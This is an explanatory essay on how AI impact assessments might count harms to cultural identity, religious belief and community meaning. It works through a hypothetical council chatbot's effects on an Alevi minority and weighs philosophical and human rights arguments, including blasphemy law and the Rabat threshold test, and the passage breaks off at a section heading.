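# Counting harms to cultural identity and belief in AI impact assessments

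## What an impact assessment does, and what a non-material harm is

An impact assessment is a procedure for identifying the likely effects of a project or system, rating them, and deciding what to do about them. Planning authorities have long required impact assessments for mines, roads and dams. Companies and public bodies now also carry them out for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, both before and after deployment. Most assessors look at safety, money, privacy and discrimination, and there is disagreement about whether they should also count non-material harms. A non-material harm is a setback to identity, religious belief or a community's shared meaning that is not itself bodily injury, financial loss or damage to property.

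Suppose a city council plans to buy a chatbot to answer questions from teachers, nurses and residents about the city's religious minorities. These minorities include about four thousand Alevis, whose faith has roots in Anatolia. Alevis worship in cem houses instead of mosques, and they disagree among themselves about whether their faith is part of Islam. A teacher may want to know if an Alevi pupil needs a day off for a ceremony, and a nurse may want to know how to treat the body of an Alevi patient who has died. Before signing the contract, council staff have to work out how the chatbot could affect Alevis.

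### The steps of an assessment

AI impact assessments would follow a sequence that comes from environmental planning. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) standardized it in 1999 in its *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*. Screening determines whether a proposal needs an assessment and how detailed it should be. In scoping, the assessors identify the issues likely to matter and set the terms of reference. IAIA already listed culture among the factors to cover, along with health and gender.

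Scoping also means deciding whose lives to look at. In New South Wales, Australia, the Department of Planning, Housing and Infrastructure's *Social Impact Assessment Guideline* (2021, updated March 2026) governs this work for large projects. Developers must establish where people will experience the effects, and the department warns them against arbitrary boundaries such as a 500-metre radius. For a chatbot, the city boundary would also be arbitrary, since a screenshot of one bad answer can reach Alevis in another country within the hour. Developers must also describe a baseline, meaning what social conditions would be without the project.

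Assessors usually identify impacts by working from a list, so that their own background does not determine what they notice. The New South Wales list has eight categories, including culture. The consultancy BSR uses human rights instead. In its guide to generative AI, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), assessors take each internationally recognised right in turn and write down how the system could affect it. Council staff using this method would note possible effects on freedom of religion and the right to take part in cultural life. For freedom of religion, they might write that a nurse who relied on a false answer could prepare a body in a way the family's faith forbids.

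Each impact then needs a rating. For human rights the standard comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), under which severity depends on scale, scope and "irremediable character". The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to those principles, explains the terms:

- Scale is the gravity of the impact.
- Scope is the number of people it affects or will affect.
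- Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before.

Gravity, scope or irreversibility alone can make an impact severe, and money affects reversibility only so far as it can restore what was lost. If a family buries its father without the rites he asked for, the scope is tiny, but the harm may be grave, and no payment lets them hold the funeral again.

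A rating also depends on likelihood, which the methods combine with severity in different ways. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed framework for rating AI harms, defines risk as the probability of an error, malfunction or exploit multiplied by its expected impact. Under that formula, a 1% chance of a harm scored at 100 counts the same as a certain harm scored at 1. The United Nations rejects this equivalence where human rights are at stake, because it holds that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact lower priority. The difference would matter to the council because a disastrous answer about a funeral may well be rare.

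The next step is mitigation. The council could ask Alevi associations to check the answers, pass every question about death to a person, or exclude religion from the topics the chatbot covers. In New South Wales, the developer rates each impact first without such measures and then with them, and what remains is the residual impact. The department wants measures with measurable effects, which is easier to achieve for dust and noise than for reverence. The United Nations also rules out offsets, so better hospital translation for Kurdish speakers would not cancel a wrong done to Alevi mourners.

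In the final stages of IAIA's scheme, a reviewer checks the report against its terms of reference, the responsible authority approves or refuses the proposal and sets conditions, and someone monitors the results. The council is also a buyer, and the United Nations expects states to use procurement, including contract terms, to promote respect for human rights. It also expects companies to repeat their assessments before major changes and periodically throughout an activity. Repeat assessments matter here because the supplier can replace the product's underlying model without council staff seeing any difference on the screen.

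### Identity, belief and community meaning

Identity is a person's or group's understanding of who they are, together with the recognition from others that this understanding partly depends on. An Alevi pupil types a question about her community and reads on the city's website that Alevis are Muslims who neglect the mosque. Although she has lost no money or service, a public authority has described her community as a defective version of another group, and her classmates can read the same answer.

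Religious belief covers what a person holds to be true or sacred, and the way of life that goes with it. Human rights law gives absolute protection to the inner freedom to hold, change or abandon a belief, which lawyers call the *forum internum*. A teenager with doubts might ask the chatbot questions over several months and get answers that consistently favour the majority's doctrine but are presented as neutral information. If this concealed steering changes his mind, he has suffered a setback to that freedom, whichever faith he ends up with, although a change of mind is not a harm in itself.

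Community meaning is the significance that a practice, story, place or symbol has for people who hold it in common. The New South Wales definition of culture comes close to it, with its "shared beliefs, customs, practices, obligations, values and stories". Alevis perform the semah, a ritual of turning movements, as part of their worship. Suppose that for years the chatbot's answers describe it as a folk dance, and festival organisers book it as one. Even if the steps and music stayed the same, the semah could lose part of what made it worship for the audience and, in time, for some of the dancers.

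### Who or what suffers the harm

The pupil is an individual, and her case fits the usual picture of a victim. Harm to a group as a group is harder to see, because it need not be the sum of what each member loses. Four thousand Alevis might each be only slightly worse off while the community loses its ability to teach the semah as a rite, or to describe itself in public in its own terms. Social impact assessors have long allowed for both kinds of harm. Frank Vanclay's *Using SIA to minimise the harm from projects* (SIA stands for social impact assessment) defines a social impact as anything people experience or feel, in mind or body, as individuals, households, groups or a whole society. *Social Impact Assessment methods* (2002), a training handout adapted from Vanclay's work, accordingly lists impacts on individuals and households, such as stigma and anxiety, separately from impacts on communities,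 such as the loss of a local language or the "debasement of culture".

A practice, a text or a shrine can also be damaged. On one view, calling this harm to the thing is shorthand for harm to the people who value it, while on another the thing itself can be the victim. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) takes the second view and lists faiths, worldviews and cultural expressions as entities that can be harmed, alongside living persons, dead persons and identity groups.

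Human rights methods focus mainly on individuals. The United Nations defines an adverse impact as an action that "removes or reduces the ability of an individual" to enjoy human rights. Of the instruments it lists for particular groups, it singles out only the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples as also covering collective rights. BSR concedes that a framework centred on individuals may not be enough to assess effects on society at large. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, describe cultural rights as both individual and collective, and the collective part as a community's right to preserve, revitalise and hand on its heritage. An assessor who recognises only harms to individuals can count damage to the semah only by identifying a particular Alevi who is worse off for it.

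### Setbacks, rights violations and offence

A person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by what happens to it. In one common sense, harm is a setback to such an interest. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg narrows this for legal purposes. Bad luck or nature can block an interest, but only human beings, alone or in organisations, can invade one, and harm in the usual legal sense requires an invasion. An earthquake therefore harms people only in the common sense. In the chatbot example, the legal sense attributes the harm to the council or the supplier.

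To decide whether people are worse off, an assessment can compare their situation with how it was before the system arrived, or with how it would have been without the system. If young Alevis were already drifting away from the cem houses, the whole decline counts as the chatbot's effect in the first comparison, but only the part the chatbot added counts in the second. The New South Wales baseline is of the second kind because it includes existing trends.

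Violating a right means failing to give people something they are owed, which can happen without setting back anyone's interests. Suppose the supplier secretly records which residents ask about Alevi worship, and nobody ever opens the file. The residents may be no worse off, but the supplier has violated their privacy. Interests can also be set back without any right being violated. For example, one cem house may lose worshippers to another because the chatbot gives accurate opening hours for both.

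Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, anger or wounded reverence, that somebody's conduct provokes. A devout reader may be deeply offended by a correct and courteous answer, yet be no worse off a week later. But a pupil whose teacher refuses her leave for a ceremony because of a false answer suffers a setback, and perhaps a violation of her rights, even if she never learns why and so never takes offence.

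How far these categories overlap depends on the definition of harm. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* shows that, under a broad definition that counts any unfulfilled desire as harm, a religious person who wants others to change their private behaviour is harmed when they ignore that wish. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, use "scope problem" for the general difficulty of restricting what counts as harm without excluding real cases. The problem matters most when harm is used to justify legal coercion, a debate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* traces from John Stuart Mill onwards. Practitioners have often left the categories mixed. The 2002 handout lists "moral outrage, blasphemy, religious affront, violation of sacred sites" under one number, which combines a feeling with the desecration of a place. Vanclay's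 definition of a social impact is wide enough to include both, so an assessor can record an impact without deciding whether it is a harm.

### Why these harms fit a standard form badly

A typical form has a row for each impact and columns for who is affected, how badly, how probably and when. The first column can understate collective harm because it records the number of people affected. Four thousand Alevis are few in a city of half a million, but they may be the whole of the community concerned. Forms for recording past incidents can also miss harm to a group. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders assign each incident only to the first layer at which harm occurred. A false answer that harms the person it concerns belongs to the layer for the system's own outputs, and a harm that exists only in aggregate is "systemic". A coder who assigns the pupil's case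 to the outputs layer cannot also record what the incident did to the community.

Many of these harms also build up from events that are trivial individually. BSR gives the example of an image generator that reproduces a gender stereotype. One picture does little, but endless variations of it, seen by more and more people, may contribute to a rise in violence against women. When the combined harm comes from several suppliers, each can truthfully report a minor impact. For this reason, New South Wales requires developers to consider their project together with other relevant future projects, which they can look up in public planning records. The council has no comparable register of the chatbots that Alevis and their neighbours already use.

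A separate difficulty is that members of a group may disagree about whether they have been harmed. The department's *Technical Supplement* (2021), a companion to the New South Wales guideline, recognises that one community may experience the same impact in opposite ways. Its example is rising house prices, which please owners who want to sell and hurt people who want to buy. Both sides agree that prices have risen, but Alevis may not agree that anything bad has happened at all. Some will find an answer that places their faith within Islam plainly right, while others will see it as erasing a separate religion. The *Technical Supplement* recommends scoping the impact separately for each group, which records the disagreement but does not resolve it. Counting the people on each side would not resolve it either. The department tells developers to weigh a community's fears by "their logical basis,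 not merely their number". That is sensible advice about traffic, but it is hard to apply when the fear concerns something sacred and the assessor does not share the belief.

Kriebitz and colleagues describe culture, religion and moral values as context-dependent and hard to quantify, and an assessor under pressure may leave out what cannot be quantified. The US Interorganizational Committee on Guidelines and Principles for Social Impact Assessment (1994) told assessors to deal with concerns "that really count, not those that are just easy to count". Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that people decide which AI risks to name, measure and address, and that the results are then presented as objective.

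Finally, an assessor may have no date to enter for the harm. A burial happens on a particular day, but nobody can name the day on which the semah became a folk dance. Meanings also shift without software, so even a clear change over ten years doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed. This uncertainty affects the severity rating too, because the United Nations notes that delay can make an impact harder to remedy. Its example is workers who lose their jobs unfairly and have moved away by the time they are offered reinstatement. Similarly, if a community waits for proof that its rite has changed, the people who could have taught the older form may be gone.

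## Arguments for and against counting these harms

Council staff could decide that harms this hard to date and rate do not belong on the form. Most of the arguments for and against leaving them out are older than AI. Political philosophers developed them in disputes over language laws, religious schooling and Indigenous rights, where the issue was what a state owes to people whose culture is under pressure. Some of these arguments are stronger or weaker when applied to an impact assessment, which is less demanding than a law because recording a harm does not by itself forbid anything.

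### Culture as a condition of choice

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka (2016), in *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*, looks back on a liberal argument for protecting cultures that he first made in 1989. It starts from individual freedom and says nothing about the worth of any tradition:

1. People have an interest in choosing how to live and in revising that choice.
2. They choose among options that a culture supplies and makes meaningful.
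3. They need their own culture for this, and another will not do.
4. Outsiders who damage a culture therefore set back the freedom of its members.

Kymlicka says the culture provides a "context of choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* illustrates the second premise with Indigenous peoples, who suffered severe social dislocation after states tried to erase their cultures.

The third premise is the weakest. Jeremy Waldron argued against it in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), saying that people need meaningful options but can draw these from many cultures at once. Kymlicka now accepts that the premise needs qualifying, since it may fail for very small cultures or when cultures merge over a long period. He also concedes that the interest in a cultural context "underdetermines" policy, because there is usually more than one way to respect that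 interest.

The argument applies less to the Alevis than it first seems to. It concerns what Kymlicka calls a societal culture, which covers education, work, religion and leisure, as among Catalans or Tibetans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that immigrant groups integrating into a larger society do not have one in this sense, and four thousand Alevis in a city whose schools other people run probably don't either. One wrong answer about the semah also leaves a young Alevi with as many ways to live as before. But if the chatbot became her main source on her own faith and never mentioned that some Alevis practise it as a separate religion, she would no longer be aware of that option. The argument supports counting harm on that scale, but offers little support for counting a single insult.

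In *Liberalism and the right to culture*, Margalit and Halbertal (1994) base the right to culture on personality, whereas Kymlicka bases it on freedom. They wrote about Israeli Arabs and ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose culture is hard to defend on the basis of choice because it settles so much of a member's life in advance. Their premises are that a culture shapes its members' tastes, relationships and standards for judging themselves, and that people have a strong interest in keeping the personality it gives them. They conclude that people have a right to culture, "not just any culture, but their own" (quoted in a Boston Review essay). The right has three possible levels: freedom from interference, recognition by the majority, and active support so that the culture can flourish.

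An assessor can use these levels to separate harms from missing benefits. A chatbot that tells Alevis how they ought to conduct a ceremony interferes with their way of life. A council that declines to pay for an Alevi archive withholds support, which is a harm only if it owed them that support. But the argument is open to what philosophers call the essentialist objection, that it treats a culture as one fixed thing all its members share. Alevis disagree about whether their faith is part of Islam. Those on each side have the same right to their own culture but want opposite answers from the chatbot, so staff cannot use that right to decide which answer interferes.

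### Misrecognition

Charles Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people come to understand themselves in dialogue with others, so how others portray them shapes who they think they are. When a society portrays a group in a demeaning way, some of its members come to accept that portrayal, and they may then fail to take opportunities even after external obstacles are gone. Taylor concludes that such misrecognition can inflict real damage as well as showing a lack of respect. As this idea spread, he remarks, misrecognition "graduated to the rank of a harm that can be hardheadedly enumerated", alongside inequality and exploitation.

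The claim that a demeaning picture can damage a person's self-image is psychological. Taylor supports it with arguments from feminism, writing about race and Frantz Fanon's work on colonialism, without measurements. He says that misrecognition can do harm, but an assessor also needs to know how often it does. The pupil who reads that Alevis are Muslims who neglect the mosque might believe it, or she might show it to her grandmother and laugh. Taylor gives most influence to "significant others" such as parents. A municipal chatbot is hardly one of these, although it carries the city's authority.

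Recognition can also confine people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* lists reification, or treating identity as a fixed object, among the criticisms of theories of recognition. Kwame Anthony Appiah made a version of this criticism in his reply to Taylor, printed in *Multiculturalism* (1994). Public respect for a collective identity tends to come with a script for how a proper member behaves, and some members will find that script as restrictive as the contempt it replaced. An Alevi teenager with no interest in ritual gains little from a chatbot that assumes every Alevi practices the semah, a ritual dance.

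Taylor argues that people may reasonably ask others to presume that a long-lived culture has something of value to offer, but cannot demand a favourable verdict as a right, because a verdict given on demand is condescending. Hasty praise can also misrecognise a culture by forcing it into the critic's categories, so that its members become "artists" who produce "works". A chatbot does this when it admires the semah as fine choreography. Staff who follow Taylor would check whether Alevis can recognise themselves in the chatbot's answers, and would not rate the answers higher for being warm.

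### What an empty row is worth

Another argument for counting these harms is that officials weigh what an assessment reports, so a harm left out of the report has no influence on them and counts in practice as zero. Robert Costanza and colleagues argued similarly about nature in *The Value of the World's Ecosystem Services and Natural Capital* (1997), writing that every decision about land implies some valuation of what the land does for people, and that policy gives these benefits too little weight because markets capture little of their value.

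Some evidence suggests that such gaps reflect who draws up the form. In *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, Brown, Larasati and colleagues (2024) reviewed qualitative studies with AI researchers and developers and found that well-resourced people and institutions strongly influence which impacts get attention. Participants in low- and middle-income countries had a broader idea of impact, which included the effects of shutting communities out of the discussion. Alexandra Xanthaki, the United Nations Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, warns in her 2025 report *Artificial intelligence and creativity* that the effects of AI on those rights "have largely been neglected".

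The second premise fails wherever someone can identify the harm without the form, such as a complaints office, a court or a councillor with Alevi constituents. It holds best where the procedure is mechanical, such as a formula that multiplies probability by impact, because an unlisted harm then adds zero to the total. Even then, the argument shows only that the value is above zero. It does not establish how large the value is, or that the entry has to be a number, since a paragraph of plain description would also inform the decision-maker of the harm. A careless entry can be worse than a blank one, because a council that has written "minor" beside the semah can say that it looked into the matter.

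### Harm and offence

The classic argument against counting these harms comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel adults against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that outrage at what other people believe or do is not harm of that kind. He gives the example of a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in their own worship. Alevis have reason to favor this argument, because if hurt feelings count as harm, a majority offended by Alevi rites can claim harm in the same assessment, and a government can use that category of harm to justify a blasphemy law.

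However, Mill's principle is about compulsion, and a council does not compel anyone by deciding what its own chatbot will say. The principle would apply much more strongly to a regulator that ordered a supplier to change a model sold to everyone. It also does not exclude every non-material harm. Taylor quotes Mill's view that a person's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". The teenager whom the chatbot steers towards the majority's doctrine has lost some of that self-direction, whether or not he feels offended.

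Feinberg, whose legal definition of harm requires an invasion of interests, treated wounded feelings separately in *Offense to Others* (1985). He allowed the law to restrain serious offence, but considered it a lesser matter than harm and gave it its own test. The test weighs the seriousness of the offence against the value of the conduct to the person engaged in it and to society. Seriousness depends on how intense, lasting and widespread the offence is, how easily people could avoid it, and whether they sought it out. Most offence from a chatbot would be weak grounds for restraint under this test, since the user can close the window.

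Feinberg found one category hard to fit in, which he called profound offence. His examples include the mistreatment of corpses, the desecration of sacred symbols and American Nazis' plan to march through Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. Knowing about such conduct is enough to cause distress. If someone has the chatbot turn the prayers of an Alevi ceremony into a comic sketch and shares it in a private group, an Alevi who only hears of it may be shaken for weeks and can't avoid the distress by looking away.

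People in profound distress are upset because they think the conduct is wrong. Banning it because of their distress would therefore miss their complaint, while banning it because it is wrong would enforce morality through law, which Feinberg opposed. He made an exception for people with a personal grievance, such as survivors whom the marchers meant to taunt. Staff who follow him would treat profound distress as a reason to check whether anyone was personally wronged, and would leave that row of the assessment empty if they found no one.

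### Whether there is a baseline

The next objection accepts that losing a culture would be a harm but denies that anyone can detect it. An assessor needs a baseline to measure loss against. Cultures are always changing, and their members disagree about what is central, so any baseline is one faction's version at one date. On this view, nobody can neutrally tell loss from change. Waldron argued that preserving a culture often means insisting on a favoured snapshot of it. Samuel Scheffler took a similar view in *Immigration and the Significance of Culture* (2007), arguing that cultures survive by changing and rejecting the idea that they should be shielded from all change.

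Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, presents the objection as a dilemma, which he finds in Appiah, Brian Barry and Scheffler, among others. If a culture consists of beliefs and values that all its members share, there are hardly any cultures, because the members of every sizeable group disagree with each other. If a culture is fluid and contested, nobody can say when it has disappeared.

A baseline like the New South Wales one answers part of this, since it allows for existing trends. But comparing a culture with the baseline shows only how the two differ, and someone must still judge whether that difference is a loss. For example, if fewer young Alevis attend ceremonies after the chatbot arrives, they may have chosen better-informed lives elsewhere.

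Kymlicka's early work distinguishes a culture's structure from its character. Quebec's culture, for example, survived the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s even though its character changed drastically. Patten objects that Kymlicka never explains how to identify a structure, and Kymlicka agrees that he was imprecise. Patten proposes that people share a culture when the same institutions have formed them, in some isolation from the institutions that form outsiders, even if they disagree about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this account, control over the schools, media and stories that form a culture's members matters a great deal, and outsiders harm members by denying them that control.

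Staff can look at who brought about a change. If Alevi elders decide to stage the semah at festivals, the rite has changed, but if festival organisers stage it because a chatbot told them it was a folk dance, Alevis have lost some control over what it means. The objection therefore defeats any attempt to measure change from an authentic original, but it is much weaker against an assessment based on who caused the change.

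One remaining difficulty is that the people inside a community who hold the controls may not speak for everyone in it. Another is that communities often describe their losses in terms that scholars reject. *Defining a Right to Culture* (Winthrop, 2002) quotes the anthropologist Christoph Brumann's remark that people often want culture in a "bounded, reified, essentialized, and timeless" form. An Alevi witness may well tell the council that the semah has never changed. Staff can doubt that claim and still accept that someone else is now changing the semah.

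### Whose claim, and how many times

Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that only individuals have claims. In his view, a culture has no life that can go well or badly as a person's can, so its decline matters only through its effects on people. Many supporters of counting these harms accept this view. Kymlicka's argument concerns individual freedom, and Margalit and Halbertal hold that the right to culture belongs to human beings.

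The main disagreement is about cultural survival across generations. Taylor observes that Quebec's language laws "actively seek to create members of the community" by ensuring that future generations still identify as French speakers, as well as keeping French available to those who want it. He thinks a liberal society may pursue this collective goal as long as it protects fundamental rights. Barry could not count people in the next century as victims merely because they did not grow up as French speakers. Kymlicka's theory is closer to Barry's here, because it requires that members be free to change their culture's character.

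Barry's principle mostly changes the wording of the Alevi assessment. "Alevism declines" could not be an entry, but Barry could accept one for grandparents who can no longer pass on the semah, or for young people who want to learn it as worship and have no one to dance it with. Staff would miss the young people's loss if they interviewed each Alevi only about private inconvenience, because a communal rite requires other people to take part.

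Critics also worry about counting the same injury twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Song's argument that most "cultural" claims are really claims of a more familiar kind, such as claims to religious freedom, repair for past wrongs or democratic inclusion. If she is right, a separate row for culture repeats harms already counted in other rows. Suppose a school refuses an Alevi pupil leave for a ceremony, and staff score this 6 as discrimination and 6 again as cultural harm. On a form that adds scores, the refusal totals 12 and outranks a data leak scored at 10.

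Staff can avoid double counting by asking whether a full remedy for one injury would leave the other in place. If the school grants the leave and apologises, the discrimination against this pupil is over. But if twenty other schools still rely on the same false answer about Alevi ceremonies, the community's standing is still damaged, and that harm deserves its own row. If no other harm would remain, the refusal is a single injury and should be counted once.

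The opposite risk is that a harm fits no row on the form and goes uncounted. Swiss voters banned new minarets by referendum, and some philosophers have defended the ban as compatible with religious freedom because Islam does not require minarets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument leaves out the cultural meaning of minarets. A form with a row for religion but none for culture would likewise leave out the cultural meaning of any Alevi custom that the faith does not strictly require.

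### Two middle positions

Some would count cultural harm only where a recognised human right already protects the interest. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protect the right to take part in cultural life. Kriebitz and colleagues base their argument on these texts, and add that cultural freedom is limited because it must coexist with equality, non-discrimination and human dignity. The position appeals partly because states have already agreed on the list of rights, so staff do not have to decide which traditions matter. It also avoids protecting a custom that degrades women simply because it is a custom.

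How much the list of rights excludes depends on how one reads it, so two assessors who both count only harms to rights could fill in very different forms. Xanthaki reads the right to take part in cultural life broadly enough to cover the interrupted transmission of craft skills, the taking of a community's designs without consent and the loss of opportunities for children to play imaginatively. She acknowledges that AI can also help people exercise this right, but she foresees an "avalanche of catastrophic consequences" if governments do not act. Much of her support comes from the 86 written submissions she received, which are better evidence of what contributors fear than of how often it happens.

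The other middle position is to record a failure to consult the community but not the loss itself. Its best support comes from philosophers who see a culture as a continuing argument among its members. For them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "what matters is not the change itself, but who or what is its source". Officials who take this position avoid ruling on sacred matters and record something they can check, such as whether a meeting took place. Xanthaki complains that companies gather cultural data "usually without any consultation or consent". A company that does this commits a wrong of this sort even if nothing bad follows.

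A council can consult a community and still harm it. It might hear every Alevi association object and then sign the contract, and the assessment's row for these harms would still be empty. The position also rewards the supplier that holds the most meetings. It works better when the community can refuse as well as comment, but then the protection comes mostly from the power to refuse.

### One worksheet, four entries

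Suppose the chatbot also drafts lesson materials, and the council never consults the Alevi associations about them. A physical education teacher asks for a worksheet on folk dances, and the chatbot includes the semah, with diagrams of the steps. An Alevi pupil, for whom the semah is a religious rite, refuses to perform it in gym kit and gets a failing mark. Other schools download the worksheet, and within a few years most children in the city, including many Alevis, first encounter the semah as exercise.

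| Position | What staff enter | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Count the harm | The pupil's mark and, in a separate row, the semah's change from rite to exercise: few people, but most of the community concerned, and hard to reverse once the older teachers die | Dislike of the worksheet with no setback behind it |
| Do not count it | The pupil's mark, as unequal treatment because of religion | Everything about the semah |
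| Count only protected rights | The pupil's freedom of religion, and the right to take part in cultural life if the worksheet makes the rite harder to hand on | A change of meaning that obstructs nobody's right |
| Count only a failure to consult | The pupil's mark, as unequal treatment, and the council's failure to ask Alevi associations | What became of the semah |

Staff would record the mark under all four positions, so the pupil would get some remedy, but what the council does next would differ. Staff who count no cultural harm would correct the mark, let pupils opt out and leave the worksheet in use. Those who record only the missing consultation would call a meeting. A rights assessor would probably withdraw the worksheet and might do nothing more. Only full counting would give staff a reason to pay older Alevis to teach the semah to children who had learned it in the gym. Full counting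 also requires the most judgement, because staff must decide that the semah is worship and that its new use is a loss, though some Alevis may be glad to see it in schools.

### Cultural benefits and offsets

Systems like this can also benefit a culture, so an assessment that lists only harms is one-sided. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed for the purpose. Some Alevis speak Zazaki, a language that many of their children no longer learn. If the council's chatbot could converse in Zazaki, teenagers could use it to practise the language.

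Whether this benefit can offset the harm to the semah depends on why the harm counts. Kymlicka's argument might allow an offset, because a language and a rite both add to the same people's options. An offset is harder to justify on Taylor's argument, because a demeaning description is still demeaning in fluent Zazaki. Margalit and Halbertal's right attaches to a person's own way of life, so a gain for Alevis who care about the language does not make up for the harm to those who care about the rite. Assessors who count only rights would follow the United Nations' rule against offsets and record the benefit without subtracting it from any harm.

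In most cases the council does not have to choose between the benefit and the harm. The chatbot can answer in Zazaki without calling the semah a folk dance, so staff can correct that description and keep the Zazaki service. The council needs to consider offsetting only when the benefit and the harm cannot be separated. For example, the best recordings of spoken Zazaki might be ritual songs that elders do not want outsiders to hear. The fair test then is whether the people who would bear the loss accept the exchange, and some will refuse to trade a sacred thing for any benefit.

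## Offence to religion, and values defined by the state

Once a council counts harm to belief, some residents will ask it to protect the belief itself. A conservative Sunni association might complain that the chatbot harms its faith by presenting Alevi worship as a valid form of Islam. If staff uphold that complaint and have the answer removed, the assessment will work as a blasphemy rule. A national government can go further by deciding which values AI systems must respect and claiming to speak for the whole culture. These risks are the most serious practical objection to counting such harms. Many countries already punish blasphemy, and at least three now write national values into their AI rules.

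### Believers and beliefs

Human rights law deals with the first danger by protecting the people who hold beliefs while leaving the beliefs open to attack. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), the main treaty on the subject, distinguishes the freedom to hold a belief from the freedom to express it. No state may restrict the first, known as the *forum internum*, even in an emergency. The second covers worship, teaching and other ways of expressing a belief, and states may limit it by law when necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. A city may therefore close an overcrowded cem house as a fire risk, but it may not penalise anyone for being an Alevi.

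Neither part entitles believers to have others speak respectfully of their faith. The inner part is harder to apply to chatbots, because Article 18 prohibits "coercion", and it is unclear whether an answer that quietly steers a doubting teenager towards the majority's doctrine coerces him. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 34* (2011) gives similar absolute protection to opinions in general, but it protects them from "interference", a term that fits hidden steering better.

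The committee consists of independent experts who monitor the Covenant. Its general comments are influential readings of the treaty, but they do not bind states as a judgment would. In the same document, the committee declares "prohibitions of displays of lack of respect for a religion", including blasphemy laws, incompatible with the Covenant. End Blasphemy Laws' *The international human rights consensus against “blasphemy” laws* reproduces the passage. The exception is advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which Article 20 obliges states to prohibit. Religion Clause's *New Interpretation of Covenant on Civil and Political Rights Rejects Blasphemy Laws* (2011) quotes the committee as saying that, even under this exception, a state may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, or punish criticism of religious leaders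 or commentary on doctrine.

Blasphemy laws tend to hurt minorities, as they have in Pakistan. When the committee told the country to end these laws in 2017, observers said that accusers had targeted atheists, Christians and Ahmadi Muslims, according to the National Secular Society's *UN tells Pakistan to end blasphemy laws and protect minorities* (2017). That April, a mob had killed a student, Mashal Khan, after a false accusation. Like Ahmadis, Alevis hold beliefs that many in the religious majority around them regard as unorthodox, so a rule against offending religion is at least as likely to hurt Alevis as to help them.

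The committee's position can be challenged from within the treaty. The Covenant allows limits on expression to protect public morals, and Cox (2020), in *Justifying Blasphemy Laws*, examines the position in that light. If a state may ban obscenity because it shocks the public, a defender of blasphemy laws can ask why sacrilege should be different. The committee's general comment partly answers this by barring states from basing such limits on principles drawn exclusively from a single tradition. A law that protects only the majority's faith would be hard to justify under that condition.

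States argued over the same distinction at the United Nations for more than a decade. From the late 1990s, members of what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation tried to make "defamation of religion" a wrong in international law, and some western democracies and human rights groups opposed them. *Same Horse, Different Color*, a Vienna thesis by von Kessler, treats Human Rights Council resolution 16/18 (2011) as the compromise. The resolution concerns intolerance, discrimination and violence against persons because of their religion or belief. It encourages governments to train officials, speak out against intolerance and support dialogue, and it calls on them to criminalise only one kind of speech, incitement to imminent violence.

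Von Kessler thinks the old idea survived by becoming part of the broader concept of hate speech, where it endangers religious and political minorities. The same thing can happen in an impact assessment, because anyone can reword a complaint about a doctrine as a complaint about people. For example, someone can change "the answer insults Islam" to "the answer humiliates Muslims", which the form has a row for.

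### The Rabat threshold test

Rewording alone achieves little under the OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted in Morocco to explain when speech becomes incitement. Its test has six parts, and according to *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide, a statement must satisfy every one of them before a state treats it as a crime:

1. Context: the social and political situation makes incitement against the target group likely.
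2. Speaker: the person has the position or standing to influence the audience.
3. Intent: the speaker means to incite the audience against the group.
4. Content and form: the words are provocative and direct.
5. Extent: the statement is public and reaches enough people.
6. Likelihood, including imminence: there is a reasonable probability that people will act on it soon.

Intent is the obstacle to applying the test to AI. Media Defence's *Module 6*, a training text for lawyers, explains that the test requires advocacy and incitement, and that carelessness or merely distributing material is not enough. A person who uses a chatbot to write a call for attacks on Alevis can have that intent. If the chatbot produces something vicious in reply to an innocent question, probably nobody has that intent, so the test is not met however much damage follows.

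This makes the Rabat test too strict for deciding what an assessor may record. The test exists to limit punishment, and recording a harm does not punish anyone. The plan also recognises less serious grades of expression. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, explains that under the plan some speech justifies civil remedies such as damages, and some justifies no sanction but still raises concern about tolerance and respect for others' rights. Most of what a council would record about a chatbot falls into that last grade. Staff can still use the test's other five parts to judge how serious an answer is. For example, a city's official chatbot has more standing than an anonymous website and a wider audience than a leaflet.

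### Four judgments from Strasbourg

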